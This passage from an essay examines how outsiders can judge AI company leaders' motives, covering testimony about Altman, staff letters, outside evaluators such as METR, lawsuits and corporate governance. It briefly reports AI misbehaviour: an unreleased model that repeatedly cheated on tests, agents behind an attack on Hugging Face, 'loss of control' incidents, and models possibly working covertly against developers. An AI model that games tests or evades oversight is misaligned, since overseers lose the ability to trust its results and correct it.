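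The testimony is better evidence than most of what outsiders hear about AI companies, because the witnesses spoke under oath and several had worked closely with Altman. Murati's evidence is especially credible because she criticised his honesty even though she had wanted him to keep his job. Sutskever estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, so he had a strong financial reason not to harm the company. But he and Murati have both since founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI.

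The accounts are also less independent than they look. Toner and McCauley were part-time directors who relied on what senior staff told them. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever said most of the screenshots supporting his memo had come from Murati. The case against Altman may therefore rest largely on the word of two senior colleagues, Sutskever and Murati, though both saw much of what they described firsthand.

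Several people who worked with Altman probably did sincerely think he was dishonest with them, which is a reason not to rely on his word alone. But most of the examples concern office politics and relations with the board. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released one model without a safety review and falsely said that it didn't need one. If that is true, it supports concerns about his motives much more directly than his treatment of his executives does.

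### The letter from OpenAI's staff

In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. His supporters took the letter as a favourable judgement of his character by the people who knew him best.

The letter shows that nearly all of the staff preferred OpenAI with Altman to OpenAI without him. They probably would not have signed it for a leader they found unbearable. But we can learn little from it about whether he had misled the board, because the directors had not shown the staff their evidence, and most employees had never seen how he dealt with directors. Sutskever and Murati, the main sources of the complaints, both signed, so someone could evidently think that Altman had lied and still want him back.

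The staff also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. The crisis put the sale in doubt, and Altman's return was the most likely way to save it. Employees who cared only about the money would have signed, as would those who admired Altman or feared that the company's work would fall apart. Signing was also easy once nine in ten colleagues had signed, particularly with Microsoft offering jobs. The letter would have looked much the same whether or not the board was right, so it is weak evidence about Altman's honesty.

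The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* launched in 2026 with over 1,100 signatories. Slower development could lose money for anyone with shares in a frontier developer, so financial self-interest does not explain their signatures in the way it could explain one in 2023. But an employee risks very little by signing when her own chief executive has already called for pacing. An outsider would learn most from people who signed by name while working for a company that opposed the idea. The letter is also about strategy, and someone can want the whole industry to slow down while still thinking that her own employer is honest.

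### One researcher who left and one who stayed

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model and the one that uses the most computing power. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives".

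Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, but did not claim it was fake. He also thought that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that it would have to cut corners as the pressure grew.

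He was also better placed to judge OpenAI than Anthropic. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to what he saw in three years "at the lab", but he had spent most of that time at OpenAI and only four months at Anthropic. A pretraining researcher with four months' experience can say a lot about the mood among his colleagues, but he is unlikely to know how Anthropic's leaders would handle a bad test result just before a launch.

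Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested. That sacrifice supports his sincerity, but he kept his OpenAI shares. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that when the political scientist Robert Reich pressed him on this at a Stanford event in November, Coxon agreed that it was "blood money" but said that he liked money. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* noted that month that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity.

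Coxon's shares are a poor reason to doubt his warning, though they make him look inconsistent. If the public took the warning seriously, OpenAI might have to slow down and his shares would probably lose value, so he was speaking against his financial interest while he held them. Fame is a more plausible selfish motive, since his posts reached over 100 million people, though he had little reason to expect that.

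The day after the announcement, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that such a plan was not clearly on track.

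Coxon and Hubinger agree about the danger, although Coxon gave up his job and Hubinger kept his. Neither resentment nor loyalty explains both views, so their agreement is good evidence of real and serious fear inside Anthropic. It is weaker evidence that the fear is justified, because they moved in the same circles and read the same research. They disagree about strategy, but not very firmly. Coxon said at Stanford that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave and might have done more good by staying to work on safety.

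We can learn less about Anthropic's motives from their exchange. Hubinger's belief that the company is trying its best is relevant, and he has had far longer than Coxon to form it. But people who stop believing this tend to leave, so we would expect the senior staff who remain to say it whether or not it is true. Coxon's only criticism of the leaders' candour, in remarks quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, was that many of them tone down their fears for the press, which is the opposite of exaggerating the danger for publicity.

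### Open dissent and the motives of leavers

Anthropic deserves some credit for the fact that Hubinger could write this. A company preparing to sell shares would not normally want a senior scientist to say publicly that it has no plan for its central problem. If Anthropic punished such remarks, he would probably have kept quiet. A company with thousands of employees and no public disagreement about a question this hard should worry outsiders more, since the most likely explanation is that employees are afraid to speak up or all think alike.

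Anthropic deserves only limited credit for tolerating this sort of dissent. Fear of AI is part of its public image, so such dissent does it less harm than it would do most companies. Its tolerance would be stronger evidence if an employee accused the leaders of breaking a promise and still had the same job and resources a year later.

Leaders can also let people talk and then ignore them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies record each objection before making a decision, and publish how many decisions changed as a result. It compares the protection objectors need with Toyota's "andon cord", which any worker may pull to stop the production line without being punished. Outsiders can't tell from Hubinger's post whether his objections have ever changed a training run, but published counts of changed decisions would help.

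People who leave an organisation can have their own motives for criticising it. In the fraud study, 29 per cent of the named employees were involved in lawsuits over wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether their employers had dismissed them for speaking up or they had spoken up in revenge for being dismissed. Former AI employees may want to justify a painful decision, promote a rival company or build a career as a critic. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and now compete with it, which gives them a commercial reason to describe their old employer as careless.

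None of this makes a leaver's claims false, just as Amodei's shares don't make his warnings false. It does mean a claim deserves more weight when a document supports it or someone with the opposite interest confirms it. Leike, for instance, was about to join Anthropic when he criticised OpenAI, but Altman conceded that Leike was right.

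## Opening the organisation to outside scrutiny

When a former employee accuses an AI company of breaking a promise, the company usually holds the documents that would settle the matter. Leike was lucky that Altman agreed with him. With outside scrutiny, someone who doesn't work for the company reads the documents, questions the staff or repeats the tests.

Outside scrutiny lets people check a company's claims, so they can rely less on trusting its motives. Suppose a company announces that its new model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon, and an outside laboratory repeats the tests and agrees. The public then has to trust the laboratory rather than the company about that result, which is easier if the laboratory gains nothing from the model's release.

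A company's willingness to let inspectors in is also some evidence of its motives. Honest companies should be readier to agree to an inspection, because they would lose only some time and perhaps a few trade secrets, while a company that has misled the public risks exposure. This holds only if the inspectors could discover the deception and publish what they found. A dishonest company that can veto the report has little to fear from inviting them.

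### Making claims checkable

Brundage and colleagues call a claim verifiable if it could turn out to be false and people can use evidence to assess whether it is true. "We take safety seriously" hardly meets this definition. They describe institutional, software and hardware mechanisms for making claims verifiable.

Institutional mechanisms change people's incentives and make their behaviour easier to see. They include third-party audits, exercises in which testers attack a system, rewards for finding flaws, and shared incident reports. For example, if a company claims that it ran every test its policy requires before releasing a model, an auditor can compare the policy with the test records.

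Software mechanisms, such as audit trails, provide evidence about a particular AI system. An audit trail records important steps in building and using the system. If a company claims that its customers use the version of a model that passed its safety tests, a reliable audit trail would reveal any later changes.

The hardware mechanisms that Brundage and colleagues recommend are more secure chips, computing power for academics who want to check industry's claims, and very precise measurement of the computing power a project uses. Published measurements would have shown, for example, whether OpenAI's superalignment team received the computing power the company had promised it.

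Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some important claims can't be verified, and that governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest. Claims about motives are particularly hard to verify. A record can show that a company delayed a dangerous model last year, but not whether it would do so again if a rival were about to overtake it.

### What outside reviewers have found

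Much of the outside scrutiny of frontier developers has come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after three years at OpenAI, where she had contributed to the report by Brundage and colleagues. She told TIME, in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and thought a neutral third party should develop tests for AI.

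*Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early, informal trials with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and says that METR did not yet have formal arrangements guaranteeing access. METR had more access by 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. It read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal critique, and interviewed key employees (METR, 2025).

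Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

Giving outside evaluators good access doesn't guarantee that they can publish freely. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR a version of its model GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards, and let it read the model's raw reasoning. But METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published evaluation, so readers couldn't tell whether METR would have written the same thing without that condition.

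After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records. Their account of what the agents did and why is much better evidence than a statement from OpenAI alone. The decision to give them access reveals less about OpenAI's motives, because the company could hardly have kept quiet about an attack on another company.

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic shows more clearly what inside access can add, because outsiders could not have reached its conclusion from Anthropic's public risk report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

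METR also allowed for enthusiasm among Anthropic's employees, who estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. METR itself estimated that development had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published earlier because it included unreleased models.

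The understatement in the August report concerned a danger that Anthropic says it watches closely, which is a reason to want outsiders to check its next report too. The mistake doesn't prove dishonesty, since METR's own range is wide and Anthropic's researchers shared METR's doubts about how to interpret the data.

### How far the September promise has been kept

In September 2026 Amodei and Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-level access to an AI company. A month later Reuters reported that their companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One of its sources said that Anthropic had since become more open in the negotiations.

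Anthropic announced its first full arrangement for outside scrutiny on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

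The arrangement for an embedded team is close to what Amodei promised, at least on paper. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed in a post that it is separate from the 11-week project behind METR's November report; ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the post. The best test of the arrangement will be how Anthropic reacts when the team wants to publish something damaging.

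Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need to be independent, and Accenture is an odd choice by that standard.

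OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four assessors, each with a narrower task:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | It can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
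| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models do as intended | The work lasts six weeks, and the public won't see results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the access is "nothing like employee level". The assessors can't read the company's Slack messages, they can speak only to certain people, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking the assessments to the White House accord. The accord asks for less than Altman promised when he said he would match Anthropic.

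OpenAI has kept only part of its promise so far, but it describes these agreements as a first phase, so it may still keep the rest. A sincere company might start with small trials because nobody has much experience of embedding outsiders, but a self-interested one would also start small and then find reasons not to expand. The difference should begin to show in early 2027, when OpenAI intends to give Transluce broader access for a second assessment.

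### The researchers who worked with METR

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR for the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni said OpenAI had implied that he leaked its intellectual property, and he denied doing so.

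OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, in which OpenAI also denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI has published no evidence, perhaps to protect the employees' privacy or its own secrets, so outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified.

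Unclear rules about what OpenAI's employees may tell outside evaluators could weaken scrutiny. Evaluators depend on employees to tell them which records matter and what an ambiguous message means. An employee who is unsure what the rules allow will probably say less than they permit. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing exactly what staff may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those rules.

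KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three also feared OpenAI would retreat from its promise on evaluators. Balesni worried in particular that it would cut off METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR instead, but the narrow terms, which all three regard as a retreat, partly support the broader fear.

### Questions to ask about METR

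The value of an outside reviewer's report depends on who chooses and pays the reviewer, and on what the reviewer can see, publish and stop. These conditions matter more for METR than for any other reviewer, because it has worked with most of the leading developers.

Anthropic and OpenAI both chose METR themselves. METR says it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. But it discloses on its *Featured Research* page that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies charge for using their models. METR uses these for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so if it quarrelled with a company, it could lose resources for its other work as well as the chance to test that company's next model.

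Olson reports that industry sceptics also point to a "laundry list" of personal connections with Anthropic that would make METR unacceptable to competitors. For example, METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2022 the center received about $1.5 million on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Holden Karnofsky co-founded. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister.

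These ties could bias METR in two ways. Rivals fear that it would favour Anthropic over them, while the public has more reason to fear that it would be too gentle with every company that lets it in. Neither seems to describe METR's published work very well. METR publicly faulted Anthropic's August risk report for understating the company's acceleration. METR also found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult tests, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

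The November report is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. METR published it two weeks before Anthropic listed its shares, when a company would normally want to avoid bad news from an outside reviewer. But investors may well be pleased to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before.

METR's most useful evidence about its own independence is in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which it worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report admits that METR depends on good relationships with companies and that this affected its choices. METR let companies withdraw from the exercise silently, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions. Readers should therefore give METR's stated criticisms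 a good deal of weight, but shouldn't be much reassured when it doesn't criticise something.

METR's access also depends on the company. Suppose a developer has done 20 training runs and one of them went badly wrong. An assessor who picks five at random has a 25 per cent chance of including the bad one, but the chance may be zero if the developer picks them. At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities, but only within the company's largest training run. The run's size makes it a sensible place to look, though METR had wanted a broad survey.

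METR doesn't always need a developer's permission to evaluate its models. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having "no company involvement". The developers had released the weights, so METR could run the models itself. It could test the models' behaviour, but it learned nothing about what the developers knew or discussed.

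The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced with METR cover access and publication, but include no power to halt training or block a release. METR can embarrass a company, which may be enough to change a decision when customers and lawmakers are paying attention. METR also has trouble hiring enough people, so a company that wanted more scrutiny might not be able to get it.

### Audits required by law

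A company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement when it becomes uncomfortable. Illinois' SB 315 addresses this problem because it includes an audit requirement for frontier developers. California's auditor registry addresses the separate problem of distinguishing qualified auditors from firms that merely call themselves auditors.

A legal requirement helps less if companies still choose and pay their auditors, because an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason not to look too hard. Listed American companies have to hire auditors for their accounts, yet in the study by Dyck and colleagues, auditors were the first to reveal only about a tenth of the externally discovered frauds. That figure understates auditors' value, since it leaves out frauds that executives never attempted because they expected an audit.

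The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants went on to pollute less. AI developers that choose and pay their own auditors create the same conflict of interest, although judging whether a model might deceive its makers is much harder than measuring smoke. A state with an auditor registry could assign auditors from it instead of letting each developer choose the most lenient one.

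### What a lawsuit brought to light

Evaluators see what a company agrees to show them. But in a lawsuit, a court can force the company to hand over documents it would never have chosen to publish, and its leaders have to answer an opponent's questions under oath. OpenAI went through this in *Musk v. Altman*, which ran from 27 April to 18 May 2026 and produced the testimony about Altman's honesty.

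Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million. His main claim was that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. Under such a trust, people who accept money for a particular charitable purpose must use it for that purpose, even if they later think of a better one. Musk said he had given the money to a non-profit that would develop AI for the public, and that Altman and Brockman had used it to build a business that made them rich. OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain only a non-profit, and that Musk had known about and supported plans for a for-profit company.

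The most revealing documents were entries from Brockman's private journal, written in 2017 while the founders argued over OpenAI's future. In one he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In another he worried about telling Musk that they were committed to the non-profit, because if they changed course three months later, "then it was a lie".

A private journal is unusually good evidence of motive because the writer isn't trying to impress anybody. Brockman clearly never expected a court to read his. The entries show that he was thinking about personal wealth, among other things, and that he saw a risk of misleading a major donor.

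Brockman replied in January 2026 that Musk had cherry-picked the entries. He said that everyone, including Musk, had already agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, and that in the journal he was deciding whether to accept Musk's harsh terms for it. This is plausible, and people do use journals to try out thoughts they later reject. But his account explains why he was thinking about money and control at the time better than it explains the worry about lying.

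The entries are also weak evidence about the worry that matters most, which is whether Brockman would release a dangerous model to make money. They are fairly strong evidence that his motives were mixed, but he could have wanted a billion dollars and still sincerely believed that a non-profit would never raise enough money to build safe AI.

Musk had his own reasons for wanting these documents made public. He leads xAI, which competes with OpenAI, and a victory could have badly disrupted OpenAI. Emails that OpenAI released show that in 2017 he wanted majority ownership and control of the proposed for-profit company. When Sutskever told him in 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, Musk answered "Yup". None of this makes the journal less authentic, but it does mean that a competitor's lawyers chose which lines the public would hear first from years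 of private writing. Outsiders should read the surrounding entries where they can, because selective quotation would make most people's journals look bad.

Musk lost because he brought his claims too late. The verdict therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission, and citing it as clearing them is a mistake. Musk said he would appeal, but an appeal would have to address timing first, so it could easily end without a ruling on what the founders intended.

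Another case may produce more. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these accusations. Unlike Musk, Bonta doesn't own a competing AI company, but as an elected official he may have political reasons for choosing a famous target.

### Good reasons for secrecy, and openness for show

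Some secrecy protects the public. A company that published everything it knew about its models' ability to design weapons, or about how it guards its model weights, would help criminals. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's November report on safety and commercial grounds, but admitted they made METR's work harder to check.

Safety and commercial reasons both favour this redaction, so outsiders can infer little from it about Anthropic's motives. An independent reviewer who has seen the hidden material can help by saying whether it supports the conclusion. METR had seen it, but said the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. A second reviewer with different personal ties and funders would make that reliance easier to accept.

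Openness can also mislead. A company can invite assessors to inspect its best-run project, publish hundreds of pages that avoid the awkward question, or announce a partnership long before there are any results. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR's promise to describe the scope, access and limits of its work at Anthropic, and that promise is a partial defence. If the company refused to give an assessor the records of a particular incident, readers should be able to learn that from the report.

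## Who can overrule the leaders

Suppose outside assessors publish a finding that an AI company's next model is dangerous, but the chief executive disagrees and wants to release it anyway. The outcome depends on whether anyone else has the power to stop him.

An assessment of motives should cover who can overrule the leaders, because any judgement of a leader's character can go out of date. A leader who is sincere today may be greedy in ten years, or may retire and leave his powers to someone worse. Bad motives also do less harm where other people can step in. If nobody else can inspect, stop or reverse the leaders' important decisions, the public depends entirely on its guess about their character.

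Accepting a check on one's power is also some evidence of good motives. A founder who mainly wants power would rarely give somebody else the right to dismiss him, unless he expected them never to use it. Keeping control is weaker evidence about motives, since a sincere founder may keep it because he trusts himself more than investors.

### Reading the documents

A company's charter, or certificate of incorporation, sets out its purpose, its classes of shares and the votes each class carries. Companies file it with the state, so outsiders can get a copy. Directors normally appoint and dismiss the chief executive, so the most important thing to check is who elects the directors.

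Another question is who can change the mission. Willison (2026) compared Anthropic's charters and found that in 2021 the company's purpose was to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions changed this to the "long term benefit of humanity". This shows that a company can rewrite its mission, although this particular change looks harmless. Elon Musk's xAI went further. It began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation and had given up that status by May 2024, but the public didn't find out until the following year.

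Investors can influence a company without votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of Anthropic's funding to revenue targets. If a long pause would make Anthropic miss a target, the threat of losing that money could matter more than any shareholder vote.

It also matters whether anyone has ever used their power to overrule the leaders. OpenAI's directors had a clear right to dismiss Altman in 2023, but a staff revolt soon brought him back. A legal right to dismiss a leader is of little use if the directors can't keep the company running afterwards.

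### Four ways to control an AI company

| Company | Who elects the directors | Legal purpose beyond profit | Known attempt to overrule the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation | Yes | Directors dismissed Altman in 2023, under an earlier structure |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of them, and the founders' votes normally decide the rest | Yes | None |
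| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes | No | Google refused to give the laboratory more independence |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | No | None |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who has about 61 per cent of the votes | No | Shareholders proposed ending his extra votes, and he defeated them |

OpenAI adopted its current structure in October 2025, after long talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The original non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation. The foundation held about 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 per cent, but the foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must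 consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

This check is probably weaker in practice than on paper. When the restructuring took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so they would have to overrule decisions they had helped make, which people rarely do. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chaired the safety committee. The foundation's wealth also consists largely of OpenAI shares, so it has a reason to want the company to grow. OpenAI presented the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as the company's own decision, so outsiders still don't know whether the committee would block a model that Altman wanted to release.

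Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answers to the chief executive of Alphabet, who answers to its board. They could stop Hassabis from doing something reckless, but they could also order him to do something he thought reckless. A power to overrule protects the public only if the people who hold it have better motives than the person they overrule, or at least different ones. DeepMind spent years asking for more legal independence, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned it down.

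At Meta and xAI the founder can overrule everyone. Zuckerberg's special shares carry ten votes each, so he controls Meta while owning about an eighth of it. Musk controls SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026. One advantage of founder control is that Zuckerberg could delay a model for a year and no investor could remove him, but nobody could remove him for releasing a dangerous model either.

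### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 as an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust's power comes from a special class of shares, Class T. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), these shares would let it elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. The board has since grown, and the Trust may now elect four of its seven directors.

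The Trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to elect directors willing to dismiss him. The trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

Accounts differ on whether the Trust can veto anything. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, describes a power to block important decisions. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* mentions only a right to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. If trustees have only that right, they have to persuade or replace directors to stop a plan before it goes ahead.

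Critics have reason to think the Trust is weak in practice. AI Lab Watch, in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, expected the Trust to have the right to elect three of five directors by November 2024. Its appointees seem to have become a majority only in April 2026, when it chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Another director, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the Trust had not filled his seat by 7 October, according to loops (2026) in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

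The empty seat mattered because it left the board with three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. For more than four months, the Trust had the right to choose a majority but didn't use it. The chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. Amodei presumably couldn't have used this power to save his own job, but he could have used it to decide a tied vote on releasing a model.

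Shareholders may also be able to weaken the Trust. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch found some protection in an early charter, which also required the votes of 75 per cent of the board to change the Trust's provisions. On a board of five that meant four directors, so the Trust's three appointees could have blocked a change. loops found no way for shareholders to override the Trust in the September 2026 charter, and concluded that this power must be set out in the trust agreement, which was still private.

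After reading the documents for the stock listing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees might refuse, but OpenAI's staff backed Altman, so outsiders shouldn't count on a refusal.

Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Only one of its first five members, Paul Christiano, was an AI alignment researcher, and he has left. When Anthropic announced a new trustee in January 2026, the Trust's chair praised his background in law, governance and international affairs. A trustee with that background may be good at noticing when a chief executive is being evasive, but would need help judging whether a model is deceiving its testers.

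Anthropic replies that the Trust is an experiment, and that people rarely get something like this right on the first try. It therefore wanted a way to correct mistakes, and it made the required supermajorities larger as the Trust gained power. It expects the trustees to focus on extreme events and leave ordinary commercial decisions alone. The need to correct mistakes is a reasonable argument for being able to amend the Trust, but it doesn't explain why the trust agreement had to stay private, since Anthropic could have published it and kept the same flexibility.

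There is no public record of the trustees opposing Amodei on anything important. They may have agreed with him or objected in private, so the lack of public opposition is only weak evidence that they are ineffective.

### What the stock listing changed

Shareholders in a listed company can usually vote out directors who sacrifice profits. Anthropic took steps to prevent this in September 2026 by asking its existing shareholders to give the seven co-founders voting control on most matters, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

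Anthropic's founders vote through a company called Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, this share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, leaving 49.9 per cent for holders of the Class A shares, which the public can buy. Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four can decide a general shareholder vote, although together the seven own only about a tenth of the company. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders. Selling more shares to the public doesn't dilute the founders' 50.1 per cent.

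Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, likens the arrangement to Zuckerberg's and Musk's. Unlike Zuckerberg, who can decide alone, Amodei needs at least three of his co-founders to agree with him. Another difference is that the Trust still elects most of Anthropic's directors.

In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that the interests of the founders and the Trust may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Anthropic defends the arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*). As at Meta, founder control does make it easier to put safety first. But a self-interested founder would want 50.1 per cent of the votes just as much, so the arrangement is poor evidence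 of the founders' motives.

The Trust is meant to check Anthropic's leaders, but its power over the board has also allowed one of them a larger part in nominating directors. That power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. She chairs the board and is the chief executive's sister.

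Anthropic's listing made its public purpose easier to enforce by lowering the stake shareholders need to sue. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its purpose. Together they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At the closing price on Anthropic's first day of trading, $2 million would buy about 20,600 shares. People harmed by a model still can't sue on this ground unless they own enough shares.

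### Three questions about saying no

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every AI developer to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do when they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

To count as an answer, a reply must name a person responsible for the decision, because naming a committee or job title lets everyone avoid blame. It must also give the date the arrangement takes effect and a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. Finally, it must describe a stopping mechanism that someone has used or has tested in front of independent observers. A company that has neither used nor tested one can still meet the standard by admitting it.

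The requirement that the power to stop a decision has been used or tested reflects experience in banking. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns for years, but it never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Counting stops can still mislead, because frequent stops may mean either that supervisors are alert or that the company keeps making bad decisions.

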